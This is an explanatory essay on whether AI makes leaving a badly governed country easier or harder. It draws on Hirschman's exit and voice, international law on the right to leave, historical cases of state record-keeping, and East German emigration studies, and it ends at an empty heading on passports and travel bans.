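# Does Advanced AI Make It Easier or Harder to Leave a Badly Governed Country?

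## What it takes to leave a country

People leave their countries for work, family or study, and sometimes because of how their government treats them. This last kind of departure is called exit, a term that also covers moving one's wealth abroad for the same reason. Its counterpart is voice, or trying to change a government from within by voting, protesting, petitioning or organising. Exit matters most to the people who leave, but it may also help those who stay, because a government that fears losing its doctors and taxpayers has some reason to treat them well.

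Artificial intelligence can make it easier or harder to leave a country. A translation model can help a family fill in a visa form in a language none of them reads, but a face-recognition camera can also identify them in an airport queue. Which effect is larger probably depends on who is leaving, what they own and which government they want to escape.

### How many people move, and how many would like to

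The usual source for migrant numbers is the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, whose *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) counts 304 million international migrants in 2024, up from an estimated 154 million in 1990. Their share of the world's population rose more slowly, from 2.9 to 3.7 per cent, because the population also grew, according to *304 million migrants worldwide* by Destatis, Germany's statistics office. About 96 people in 100 still live in the country they come from. The Migration Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, takes the series back to 1960, when there were 77.1 million migrants, or 2.6 per cent of the world's population.

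These totals are a poor guide to how many people are escaping their governments. Statisticians count migrants by country of birth, or by citizenship where they lack birth data, regardless of why they moved. A nurse who moved in 1975 counts the same as a refugee who arrived last spring. Work clearly accounts for much of this migration. The *World Migration Report 2026*, from the UN's migration agency, IOM, puts the increase in migrant workers between 2013 and 2022 at more than 30 million.

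Far more people want to leave their country than do leave. The polling firm Gallup asks adults around the world whether they would ideally like to move permanently to another country. In 2025, 15 per cent said yes, or about 900 million people, down from a record 16 per cent from 2021 to 2024, according to Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* (2026). The share was 33 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 25 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but also 21 per cent in the European Union and 20 per cent in the United States and Canada, so the wish to move is a poor measure of bad government. Ray and Pugliese also caution that wanting to move is not the same as planning to. In Honduras the share fell from above 50 per cent in several earlier years to 35 per cent in 2025. The fall coincided with changes in US immigration policy, and people's answers may partly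 depend on whether they think they could move.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. A dissatisfied customer can stop buying, which is exit, or complain, which is voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment, giving complaints time to work.

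Hirschman cared most about how these responses affect one another. When a customer leaves, the firm loses money, but its managers don't learn what went wrong. A complaint gives them that information, but complaining takes effort and usually requires other people to join in. A complaint is harder to ignore when it comes from someone who could credibly leave. But departures can also weaken the pressure to improve, because the people who would complain loudest are often the first to go. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway was losing freight to lorries. The most demanding shippers switched to the road, leaving few to press for better service. The railway stayed bad because its managers faced little pressure from the remaining shippers and could replace the lost revenue with public money.

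Governments can be in the same position as those railway managers. If a state's income comes from oil, or from another source that does not depend on the people leaving, it loses little when they go and may even be rid of critics. Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of when the threat to leave restrains a ruler. All of them assume that people can leave, but leaving a country is much harder for a citizen than switching from rail to a lorry firm is for a shipper.

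### The right to leave and its limits

On paper, the right to leave a country is nearly universal. Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is, and its Article 12 binds the states that have joined it to much the same rule.

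Article 12 also allows a state to stop someone from leaving, but only if the restriction has a basis in law, is consistent with the rest of the Covenant, and is necessary to protect national security, public order, health, morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). A law that limits departure must use precise criteria and may not give officials unfettered discretion. The restriction must be the least intrusive one that would achieve its purpose, and proportionate to the interest at stake. Under this test, a state may not stop a person from leaving merely because he holds "State secrets", or require a woman to have a man's consent or escort.

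The right to leave covers holidays as well as permanent emigration, and it includes the right to obtain a passport, since few people can travel without one. Many of the obstacles to leaving involve passports. The UN Human Rights Committee listed ways in which states obstruct departure without forbidding it: fees far above the cost of the document, unreasonable delays, and demands for statements from employers or relatives or for a return ticket. Some applicants lose their jobs or see their children expelled from school. States refuse passports to others on the ground that they harm the country's good name.

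China, which has signed the Covenant, is a recent example. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2025 that police in dozens of localities were demanding extra paperwork from passport applicants because the authorities associated those places with online fraud or "unlawful" emigration. An applicant might need bank statements, an employment contract, proof of social security contributions and the approval of several police and Communist Party offices. Many succeeded after weeks or months of going from office to office, and some gave up. There is no published list of the affected places. Human Rights Watch relied on official complaints and on posts by residents and travel agents, and confirmed the practice directly only with people from Fujian province, so its extent is uncertain. Many states still have some form of exit control, and the committee can criticise them but cannot make a government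 issue a passport.

### No matching right to enter

A person who leaves a country needs another to enter, but international law protects entry much less than exit. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 15* (1986), the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives foreigners no right to enter or live in another state, which may in principle decide whom to admit. The committee allowed for exceptions in cases involving discrimination, inhuman treatment or family life. Bauböck (2006) writes in *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry* that emigration is a universal human right, but only a state's own citizens have an unconditional right to enter it.

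In *The Incomplete Right to Freedom of Movement* (2018), the legal scholar Moria Paz argues that human rights law lets people enter a country in three main situations. They may return to their own country, which does not help someone fleeing it. A state may choose to admit them. Or they may claim protection as refugees, but generally only after reaching the state's territory or coming under the control of its agents. The main treaties forbid states to send people back to persecution or torture, a rule known as non-refoulement, but give nobody the right to enter to ask for that protection. Paz argues that this favors people who can physically make the journey, including strong young men, and leaves many others in camps and borderlands.

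*The Human Right to Leave*, a philosophy dissertation, argues that international law already contains a form of symmetry between the right to leave a country and the right to enter one. Even if this reading is correct, it does not give anyone a visa. Refugee status is open only to people already outside their country of nationality, so people whose government won't let them leave cannot get it.

### When is a jurisdiction bad?

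For someone who wants to leave, a bad jurisdiction is a state that persecutes them, takes their property or seriously fails them. This definition depends on both the person and the state, so it does not rank countries. The same government can be bad for a reporter it threatens with prison and tolerable for a dentist.

The clearest cases involve persecution, and the most disputed involve taxation. A business owner may call a wealth tax confiscation, while his neighbours answer that he made his fortune using schools, roads and courts that they all paid for, and that his leaving means they must cover the cost. In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Sam (2021) puts the neighbours' case in legal terms, arguing that legitimate nations that respect human rights should be free to tax emigrants on their worldwide income for as long as necessary to recover great losses that unrestricted emigration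 has unjustly caused those nations.

A lot depends on what "legitimate" and "respect human rights" mean. A government that jails its critics could not rely on Sam's argument, but many cases are less clear, such as an authoritarian state with an ordinary income tax, or an elected government that imposes a special levy on one hostile newspaper owner. It seems reasonable to ask whether the charge applies generally, whether an independent court can review it, and whether officials use it to punish. People will still disagree about the answers. The dispute matters because a method that hides a persecuted journalist's savings from her government will hide a tax evader's just as well.

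### Departure as a chain of steps

A departure succeeds only if several things go right in order. Suppose there are four of them: getting a passport, crossing the border, gaining admission to another country, and earning enough there to stay. Let p₁ be the chance of getting the passport, p₂ the chance of crossing the border given that the person has the passport, and so on down the line. The chance P that the whole departure succeeds is then the product:

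P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four steps has a 0.9 chance of success, P is 0.66, so about a third of attempts fail even though no single step looks hard. If the chance of admission falls to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.9, P drops to 0.22. Tools that made the other three steps certain would raise P only to 0.3, and raising the chance of admission to about 0.41 would do as much. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an impressive technology can change little for most people who want to leave if it acts on a step that was not stopping them.

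The chances are conditional, so how someone gets through one step can change the odds at the next. An online passport application may be quicker than a paper one, but it also lets the interior ministry see immediately who is thinking of travelling. In that case p₁ goes up and p₂ may go down. A government that connects its passport, tax and police records might lower several of the chances at once.

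Odds are only part of the decision. Trying costs money whether or not it works, some savings may not survive the move, and failure can bring punishment. As a rough rule, an attempt is worth making when

P × (V − (1 − s) × W) > C + (1 − P) × F

Here V is how much better life abroad would be than life at home, W is the person's savings, s is the share of savings that survives the move, C is the cost of trying and F is the penalty for failing. If s is one half and, in years of income, V is 10, W is 4, C is 1 and F is 5, the attempt makes sense when the chance of success, P, is above 0.46. The chain with four steps at 0.9 exceeds this threshold, but the chain with the weak step stays below it even if every other step becomes certain.

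Suppose next that the government starts to imprison people it catches leaving, or to dismiss their relatives from their jobs, and F rises from 5 to 20. The threshold rises to 0.75, so even the 0.66 chain is below it. A state can therefore keep people in by making failure frightening enough, without making any step harder. It can also reduce V, the value of success, by threatening emigrants after they have moved abroad.

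### The AI abilities that matter, and four people

Only a few AI abilities matter much along this chain. Face recognition can identify people at the border and in the streets on the way to it. Software that processes text at scale can search private messages for signs that someone is preparing to leave, or search the immigration rules of thirty countries for one that would admit her. Record linkage, which matches entries about the same person across databases, lets an official connect a passport application with the sale of a flat. Translation helps emigrants deal with foreign offices, and it also helps agents monitor what exiles write abroad. AI can also do ordinary office work, which includes drafting an asylum statement or a job application very cheaply, as well as some of the jobs a newcomer would apply for.

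How these abilities balance out will differ between people, and four imagined cases help to keep the differences in view.

The first is a dissident journalist. She has contacts abroad and a strong claim to asylum if she can reach a safe country, but her government knows her name and face. She is most likely to fail at the early steps, such as getting a passport. *Leave or Return*, a compilation of rulings on the right to leave, includes the complaint of a Uruguayan named Lichtensztejn, who told the UN committee that his government had denied him a valid passport without explanation, allegedly to punish him for what he had said about human rights violations. If the journalist fails, she may spend years in prison, but staying may be just as dangerous, so even a poor chance of getting out can be worth taking.

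By contrast, a software engineer with modest savings is of no particular interest to officials. He can probably get a passport and may find an employer abroad to sponsor his visa, but his prospects depend on whether foreign firms continue to want his skills. Losing money on the way out would also hurt him, and he can't afford specialist advice on how to avoid it.

The low-wage worker may live under the same government and dislike it as much, but she struggles to pay for an attempt to leave. Over a third of the world's people could not get by for a month if their income stopped, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Migration in a warming world* (2026), which uses a 2024 global poll. For someone in that position, the passport fee, the fare and a few weeks without wages can stop her before she reaches a border. Few countries offer visas for the work she does, so admission is probably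 the step she is most likely to fail.

The last case is a wealthy business owner. He can hire lawyers, and some countries grant residence in return for an investment, so admission is seldom his main problem. He may be fleeing officials who want to seize his company, or he may want to pay less tax. Either way, he has the most to lose in the move, because he cannot take his land and machinery with him and would have to sell them first, perhaps to a buyer who knows he is in a hurry.

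## What earlier information technologies did to the power to leave

For most of history, rulers mainly taxed land, which nobody can take abroad. To tax a field well, a ruler had to know roughly what it yielded, but its farmers knew that far better than he did. If he demanded too much, they might revolt or move away, and if he demanded too little, he lost revenue.

### Rulers who could not see the harvest

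Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argue that this ignorance pushed many rulers into sharing power. A council drawn from the population could tell the ruler what people could pay and help him collect it. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, adds that rulers consulted more when their subjects could easily move elsewhere, and when they needed those subjects to fight. He calls this arrangement early democracy, a broad term that includes councils of a few notables. Such a council could have influence without a formal veto because it knew things the ruler didn't. Its members had some reason to be honest with him if they wanted something from him, such as protection from raiders.

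To separate the two constraints on the ruler, suppose a village harvests either ten sacks of grain or six, with equal probability, and he can't tell which. The villagers will stay as long as they keep two sacks, because they could get about that much by moving. If the ruler knew the harvest, he could take eight sacks in a good year and four in a bad one, an average of six. Since he doesn't, he will probably ask for four every year, because asking for eight would lose him the village in the first bad year. Honest advice about the harvest is therefore worth up to two sacks a year to him, and he may give the villagers a say in government to get it.

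Suppose the ruler then hires a surveyor who can estimate the harvest from the soil. He now collects six sacks on average without consulting anyone, and the villagers, who used to keep six sacks in a good year, keep two every year. He still can't push them below two as long as they can leave. If he also stops them from leaving or revolting, that limit disappears too, and he loses nothing by overcharging them. Knowing what people produce and controlling where they go are separate powers, and a government can have one without the other.

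Ahmed and Stasavage tested the first part of this argument on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. They couldn't observe what past rulers knew, so for each society they measured how much the potential crop yield, in calories, varied across nine neighbouring squares of land, each about ten kilometres wide. The more it varied, the harder it should have been for a ruler to guess what any one village could pay. The main regressions in the *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* cover about 158 societies, about 60 per cent of which had councils. After controlling for region and other geography, societies with twice the variation were about four percentage points more likely to have a council.

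That effect is modest, and it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis also accounts for each society's principal crop, which shrinks the sample to 128 societies. The relationship is strong in Mesoamerica and the Andes but absent in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage had expected some regional differences, since hidden harvests should matter only where people can credibly threaten to leave or revolt, but they have no regional measure of that threat. A more convincing check uses the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492, which changed how much yields varied from place to place. Councils were more common where this variation had increased more, and fixed features of the land can't easily explain that.

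A ruler could also do without a council by hiring officials to assess the harvest. Among societies without bureaucrats, those with councils had clearly more variable land than those without councils. The difference disappears among societies with bureaucrats, and also among those with writing. Stasavage finds councils just as often in societies with writing, so writing didn't abolish them by itself, but it seems to have made them less necessary. He also thinks people already used to meeting in an assembly had a better chance of controlling a bureaucracy that came later.

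The evidence on movement is simpler and rougher. In data on 172 Native American groups in western North America, Stasavage finds councils in more than three-quarters of the groups with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile. The share falls as density rises, reaching zero above 25 people per square mile. He reads high density as a sign that people had nowhere else to go, but it could also reflect other things that came with crowding, such as intensive farming, which made harvests easier to observe. Councils were also less common among the most thinly settled groups, perhaps because meeting was difficult.

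Colonial North America is probably his most telling case. The companies that ran the English colonies tried to govern from above, but land was plentiful, labour was scarce, and unhappy settlers could often move on. The threat to leave won settlers political rights, and Virginia had an assembly of colonists by 1619. The same shortage of labour gave the colonists a reason to enslave Africans, who could not make that threat and gained nothing from it. They had not been free to refuse the voyage and, if they escaped, could hardly blend into the white population.

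Meanwhile, states in other parts of the world had learned to gather more information. By the late fourteenth century Chinese officials were drawing "fish scale" maps, named for their pattern of small plots, which recorded soil quality so the state could set a tax rate for each plot. Europeans produced no soil maps until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Stasavage estimates that the Song emperors in 1086 collected more than ten times as large a share of their economy in revenue as English or French kings did around 1300. Chinese writers praised soil-based taxation as fair because it matched the tax to the ability to pay, and it may well have been, but it also left farmers with less to bargain over.

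### Refuge in the hills

Some people escaped demanding rulers by moving beyond their reach. The highlands between central Vietnam and north-eastern India, which some scholars call Zomia, cover 2.5 million square kilometres and have about 100 million people. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) argues that hill societies there were largely made up of runaways, who over two thousand years had fled slavery, conscription, taxes and forced labour in the valleys. The valley kingdoms regarded them as primitives who had not yet learned to grow wet rice.

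The mountains protected them because moving soldiers and grain uphill was slow and expensive, which Scott calls the "friction of terrain". Hill farmers made themselves even harder to tax by living in scattered groups and shifting their fields. The valley states, which needed labour more than land, tried to mark the people they had. According to a review of Scott's book in La Vie des idées (2013), the Thai and Burmese states systematically tattooed their taxpayers, which gave them a mark that was harder for a runaway to get rid of than a document.

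Scott himself calls the thesis controversial and the written record somewhat speculative before 1500. Critics, including the historian Victor Lieberman, doubt that flight explains as much about hill society as he claims. But even a weaker version of the thesis describes a kind of exit that hardly exists any more. A family that reached the hills might have to reach an agreement with its new neighbours, but it didn't need a state to admit it.

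Scott says his argument largely stops applying after 1945 because of "distance-demolishing technologies", which include railways, all-weather roads, the telegraph, helicopters and information technology. Most of these move soldiers and settlers. A telegram about a rebellious village was of little use to a capital that couldn't send anyone there, so communications probably ended the hills' use as a refuge only in combination with transport. Governments also moved loyal people from the valleys into the uplands, which contributed as much as any technology.

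### Passports and registers

Once there was no ungoverned land left to run to, people could leave one state only by entering another, and both leaving and entering increasingly required papers. The sociologist John Torpey argues in *The Invention of the Passport* (2000) that modern states took over the authority to decide who may move, which lords, masters and other private parties had once shared. To use that authority, officials had to identify people, so a passport was only as reliable as the records of births, names and addresses behind it.

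A typical European government kept far better records in 1880 than in 1780 but often did less to stop people leaving. French revolutionaries dropped passport controls as a relic of the old regime, then restored them in 1792 because they feared émigrés and foreign plots. Much of western Europe relaxed its passport rules in the later nineteenth century, when railways carried large numbers of travellers and employers wanted mobile workers. For a few decades, governments were able to control departures but saw little reason to. They brought the controls back during the First World War and kept them afterwards.

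Internal passports restrict movement before a person reaches the national border. The Soviet Union introduced them in 1932 for people in cities and some other areas. For decades most collective farmers had none, so they could not legally settle in a city.

Papers could also help people who had already got out. After the Russian civil war, hundreds of thousands of refugees had no government willing to vouch for them. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' high commissioner for refugees, created a travel document for them, and more than fifty governments eventually recognised it. The Nansen passport used the same technique as any other passport, a named document with an official stamp. It was useful because the home state could not refuse or cancel it and other states had agreed to accept it, although they had not agreed to let every holder in.

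Before the Second World War, the Dutch government had built an unusually complete population register for ordinary administration, with a card for each resident that included religion. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, describes how the German occupiers used this register, along with a special registration of Jews, to find people for deportation. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with about 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

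The register can't explain all of that difference. The Netherlands also had a harsher occupation regime than Belgium or France and no border with a neutral country, and survival varied widely between Dutch towns that kept the same kind of records. But members of one resistance group thought the files important enough to risk their lives destroying them. In March 1943 they attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives and destroyed part of its records, and the Germans executed most of the group. An elected government had collected those records for harmless purposes, but a person who told a clerk her religion in 1938 could not withdraw that information in 1941.

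### Biometric cards in Andhra Pradesh

People are sometimes better off when their government can identify them. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards to stop officials from stealing wages and pensions meant for poor people. The cards linked each recipient to a bank account and to fingerprints. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received the system, so they could compare early places with late ones.

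*Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that after two years only about half of payments in the early subdistricts used the new system. Even so, workers on the public employment scheme got their money faster and spent about a fifth less time collecting it. Their households earned 24 per cent more from the scheme, although the government spent no more on it, which suggests that officials were stealing less. Over 90 per cent of recipients who had used the cards preferred them to the old method.

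This is better evidence than most of the history above, because chance decided who got the cards first. But it concerns wages and pensions, and the recipients wanted officials to know who they were and were not trying to escape the government of Andhra Pradesh. The details of a scheme also matter, even when everyone involved agrees on its purpose. The same researchers later found that in the state of Jharkhand, requiring biometric checks for food rations did not by itself reduce theft, and cut the benefits of people who had not already registered an ID.

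### The forecast of escape from territory

*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg, is the best-known prediction that information technology would favour people who want to leave their country. They argued that the size of governments depends on how much can be gained by force. Gunpowder had favoured large states that could pay for large armies, and industrial wealth was easy to tax because factories couldn't move away. They predicted that microprocessors would reverse this. Able people would earn and store their money in cyberspace, behind encryption that no army could break, and live wherever they liked. Governments would have to compete for them as firms compete for customers, and the welfare state would run short of money. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the gains to go to a mobile elite, and foresaw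 an angry reaction from governments and the people left behind.

The investor Balaji Srinivasan revived the idea in *The Network State* (2022), but made groups central to it. His network state begins as an online community that can act together. The community pools money to buy land in many places, connects them through the internet, and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition from existing states. Someone who dislikes her government could join a new society without first having to persuade people in the old one.

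Some of this has happened. Bitcoin appeared in 2009 as a form of money that no central bank issues. Many professionals can now work for an employer on another continent, and dozens of governments offer visas to attract them, which is close to what Davidson and Rees-Mogg described. The predicted fiscal collapse has not happened. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax revenue averaged about a third of national income in both the late 1990s and 2024. Governments learned to get financial data from banks and from one another. They could also still reach taxpayers physically, because people who protect their keys with encryption still live in houses, send their children to school and have to show passports at the airport.

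A dispute in Malaysia in July 2026 was a small test of the newer version of the forecast. Srinivasan had founded Network School, a community for start-up founders and remote workers, in Forest City, a development in Johor. Social media users alleged that it had brought in Israelis. Malaysia bars holders of Israeli passports without special permission, but an Israeli citizen may lawfully enter on another country's passport. Immigration officers inspected the community and found that its members had valid travel documents, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). Critics also complained that Srinivasan's plan for communities separate from existing states threatened Malaysia's sovereignty.

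On 21 July the local council revoked the licences anyway and ordered all activities to stop the next day. The Straits Times' *Network School in Forest City ordered to cease operations* (2026) lists the council's stated reasons, none of which involved passports: one unit lacked a business licence, another had permission only for office use, and a signboard did not match the approved application. Johor's chief minister supported the decision and said that no company stood above the sovereignty of the country's laws. The Straits Times' *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed* (2026) reports that by the next morning a closure notice was on the main entrance and workers had removed or covered signs.

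It is hard to tell how far the licensing breaches caused the closure and how far they were a convenient way to end a political row. Either way, a city council needed only its ordinary powers over premises to shut the place. The members had already obtained valid documents and entered another state, which most people who want to leave their countries fail to do.

An optimist could reply that the members lost a campus but kept their community, which can look for a better host. *State-Exit*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger deepbitcheesebrew, reports that Srinivasan announced an agreement with Kazakhstan a day later, and argues that the community had merely exchanged one sovereign for another. A single blog post is weak evidence of the Kazakh deal, but the argument holds for any new host, since a government that grants a licence can withdraw it. Being able to move gives a group some bargaining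 power, particularly if it brings money. The settlers in Virginia already had this power, and it is much less than independence from territory.

### Who holds the record, and who can act on it

The technologies that strengthened states against people trying to leave, such as soil maps and population registers, gave one office a record of many people, most of whom could neither correct it nor withdraw from it. The office could also send someone to the field or the house. The technologies that helped people leave gave them something the home government could not easily take back. For a nineteenth-century European emigrant, this might be a letter from a cousin in Chicago with news about wages and perhaps a prepaid ticket. For a Russian refugee in the 1920s, it was a document that other governments would accept.

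Face recognition and record linkage belong with the register. They make old records more useful to whoever holds them, and they could weaken a protection people used to have, the cost of clerks. Philip the Fair, who ruled France around 1300, had a permanent central bureaucracy of a few dozen people, so he had to negotiate with one local group after another to raise money. Software that can read and sort millions of files would give a poor or disorganised government some of the capacity that once required a large civil service. In their appendix, Ahmed and Stasavage name technology that makes production easier to observe as one reason government by council might not last. The effect is probably smaller where employers already report every salary to the tax office, and larger where most people work for cash.

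Translation and cheap legal advice are more like the cousin's letter. From them, a person leaving can learn what is on the other side and how to get there, even if she has no cousin there. A medieval farmer could do very little with a copy of the tax map, but an emigrant today may use much the same AI model as the ministry that issues her passport. She does not have the ministry's data, though, which may include her travel history, her tax returns and the names of her relatives. She usually can't find out which of these an official has looked at.

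## How governments choose whom to hold and whom to let go

A government with detailed records on its citizens can treat each one differently when they ask to leave. Few authoritarian governments now try to keep nearly everyone in, as North Korea and Eritrea do, and few let everyone go. Most practise selective emigration, allowing or forcing some people to leave and keeping others in. A government can also reverse its decision about someone. China jailed the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011 and confiscated his passport, then returned it with little warning in 2015 and let him travel.

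About 79 per cent of autocracies restrict emigration, compared with 4 per cent of democracies, according to *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a summary of the political scientist Hans Lueders's work by CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre. Lueders took these figures for present-day governments from V-Dem, a project that rates political freedoms around the world. They count any restriction on foreign travel, so a state that denies passports to a few dozen critics counts the same as North Korea. In a slightly different count for 2020, about 82 per cent of autocracies restricted exit without sealing their borders. Since about 2008, roughly two-thirds have used exit visas (permits that citizens need in order to leave), no-travel lists or passport controls.

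Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, ask why some autocrats let people leave much more freely than others. Emigration can help a ruler by bringing in trade, investment and money that emigrants send home, and by leaving a more loyal population behind. But it also exposes citizens to democracy abroad, which can endanger him. Miller and Peters used half a century of migration data to estimate, from each country's geography and economy, how many people would emigrate and where they would go. Countries whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and autocrats in those countries restricted exit in response. Where the expected flow of economic migrants was larger, autocrats lasted longer and allowed freer exit.

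A government that decides case by case who may leave would like to lose its opponents and keep its doctors, which is difficult when some doctors are also opponents. According to the safety-valve argument, a ruler gains by letting critics go. During the Mariel boatlift in 1980, Cuba let out several thousand current and former political prisoners, along with about 10,000 protesters who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. Syria, by contrast, has required engineers to work for the state for five years before they can leave.

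Critics may also leave in large numbers without any official choosing them. Futures of Difference's *The Democratic Drain Behind Failed Uprisings* describes how as many as seven million people have steadily left Iran since the 1970s. Many of the first to leave were political opponents and religious minorities, and later emigrants were more often students and professionals. If people with democratic views are more eager to emigrate anyway, finding many of them abroad doesn't show that their government wanted them gone. Researchers also need to know whom the government refused permission to leave.

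### Who got out of East Germany

East Germany kept files on the people it refused. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, it still authorised about 25,000 departures a year, and officials considered each application carefully. The same two political scientists and a colleague drew a random sample of applicants from East Berlin whose files were open in the 1980s. Their research assistants read 540 application files, totalling more than 20,000 pages, and coded what each applicant had done and how the state had responded.

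Officials approved 29 per cent of first applications. Applicants who had actively opposed the government were about 12 percentage points more likely to succeed than similar applicants who had not, a relative increase of about half. Active opposition included quitting a job for political reasons or complaining to officials. The difference was 20 points for the most threatening kinds, such as protesting, joining an opposition group or contacting Western media. Private dislike of socialism made no clear difference, and neither did wanting to join relatives in the West, the reason applicants gave most often.

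East Germany was less likely to approve applications to leave from people whose work it needed. A professional had less than half the chance of an otherwise similar unemployed person, and officials rejected doctors and nurses, saying that their patients would suffer. People over sixty had about a 60 per cent chance of approval, compared with one in four for everyone else. Once pensioners moved to West Germany, it had to support them. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, the state security service, applied much the same reasoning to political prisoners, complaining to colleagues that they were eating the country's food.

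The state responded to first applications by putting 59 per cent of applicants under surveillance or in prison, and surveillance often brought long interrogations and trouble at work. Active opponents were about 16 percentage points more likely to be treated this way, but also more likely to get out. Professionals were treated this way less often, presumably because the state wanted them to keep working.

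The study covers one city and relies on the regime's own notes about who was an opponent. Officials who had already decided to get rid of someone may have recorded that person's offences more carefully. West Germany also gave East Germans automatic entry and citizenship, an advantage few would-be emigrants have today. Even so, the pattern holds when the researchers leave out unusual years or control for family ties and education. It also fits the government's secret instructions, including a 1977 directive that allowed officials to release people with hostile views if keeping them posed an immediate danger to national security.

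Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, reassembled East Germany's secret prisoner database and found that the state imprisoned more people who tried to cross the border without permission as job prospects in West Germany improved. Foreign demand for workers' skills gave them more reason to leave and the state more reason to stop them. Horz and Marbach compared occupations whose prospects had changed by different amounts, which makes a general crackdown a less likely explanation.

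### The application as a test

Punishing people for asking to leave and then letting them go can help a dictator identify his opponents, who have good reason to keep quiet. By the late 1980s the Stasi's files filled 125 miles of shelves, but the agency still struggled to identify people who disliked the regime and complained only at home. Some of them revealed themselves by applying to emigrate, and the penalty for applying helped the government sort them.

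Suppose leaving is worth 10 to a convinced opponent of the government and 4 to a man who mainly dislikes his flat, and that half of applications succeed. Each will apply only if the penalty for applying is less than half of what leaving is worth to him, which is 5 for the opponent and 2 for the other man. If the state sets the penalty at 3, only the opponent applies. At 1 both apply and the state can't tell them apart, and at 6 neither applies.

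Officials usually began by pressing the applicant to withdraw, sometimes with an offer of better housing, which might satisfy someone who wanted to leave because of a bad flat. People who persisted could lose their jobs or university places. Those who kept applying despite this had shown that neither threats nor favours were likely to win them over. Opposition affected approval almost three times as much among people applying for at least the fourth time as among first-time applicants.

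This system's weakness was that it rewarded people for causing trouble. Once people suspected that opponents got out more easily, even those who had never been political had a reason to start. Applicants left official organisations, refused to vote and tied white ribbons to their car aerials, and some repeatedly broke the law. The penalties discouraged people from pretending to be opponents, but they could not be so harsh that real opponents gave up too.

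### The 1983 reform

Lueders studied the effects of East Germany's decision in September 1983 to let anyone with family abroad apply for an exit visa. The government badly needed West German loans, and the Soviet Union was also pressing it to make humanitarian concessions. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, partly because people cited very distant relatives. About 65,200 more people left in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate, though CDDRL puts the number at about 62,500.

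The government hoped to get rid of criminals and political enemies and to reduce the demand to leave. To see whether it succeeded, Lueders compared counties with high and low emigration before and after the 1984 wave. Ordinary crime, such as theft, fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others. This fits the safety-valve argument, but the result does not hold when he measures crime per resident, so part of the fall may reflect a smaller population.

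Border crime, by contrast, increased. Attempts to cross illegally fell by about 15 per cent in the first year, then rose sharply from 1987. Lueders estimates that they rose by more than 200 per cent in the high-emigration counties over the whole period after the reform. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain this, because successful escapes increased as well. Petitions to the government about exit visas also rose by about half in these counties.

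Each person who left became a contact in the West for those at home, and neighbours could see what had worked. Officials complained in an internal government report that one approved departure usually produced one or two new applicants. The regime still kept the system almost until the mass departures of 1989. Letting some people go can evidently ease the pressure on a government for a year or two but increase the number who want to leave.

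### Selection without the test

The East German studies suggest how a government might use AI to decide whom to let go, although they do not test this. Through the application process, the government could learn how strongly a person opposed it and how much it would miss her work. A state that can learn both from data it already holds does not need to make her apply. Her messages, contacts and movements may suggest how she feels about the government, and her tax and employment records show what she does. Software could combine this data and suggest, before she asks for a passport, whether to issue one, delay it or encourage her to leave.

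AI would mainly reduce the work needed to decide each case. East German applications passed through a local council and several levels of the Stasi, and after 1983 Mielke had to approve each successful one himself. An AI model could read the 20,000 pages in the Berlin sample in an afternoon. Governments without a large bureaucracy have often had to select by group, allowing or refusing exit to whole regions or ethnic minorities, and AI would let more of them choose person by person. AI could also make finer distinctions, such as between a nurse whom a hospital could replace within a week and the only anaesthetist in a province.

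Finer selection would help some people. An applicant from a town that officials associate with fraud might get her passport sooner if they could see that she wasn't involved. The result for a known dissident would depend on whether her government thinks she is more dangerous at home or abroad. Someone with valuable skills who has kept her opinions to herself would probably lose the most, because she could no longer choose whether to reveal that she wanted to leave.

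Data could also be a worse guide than the old test. Criticising the government in a private message is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job, so it is weaker evidence of how determined someone is, and people who know that software reads their messages will write more carefully. If angry posts seemed to help people get out, others would write them, just as East Germans hung up white ribbons. A secret score would make this harder because nobody could see exactly what had worked. Secrecy would not remove the other cause of rising demand, since every emigrant would still have friends and relatives at home.

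### Passports and travel bans today

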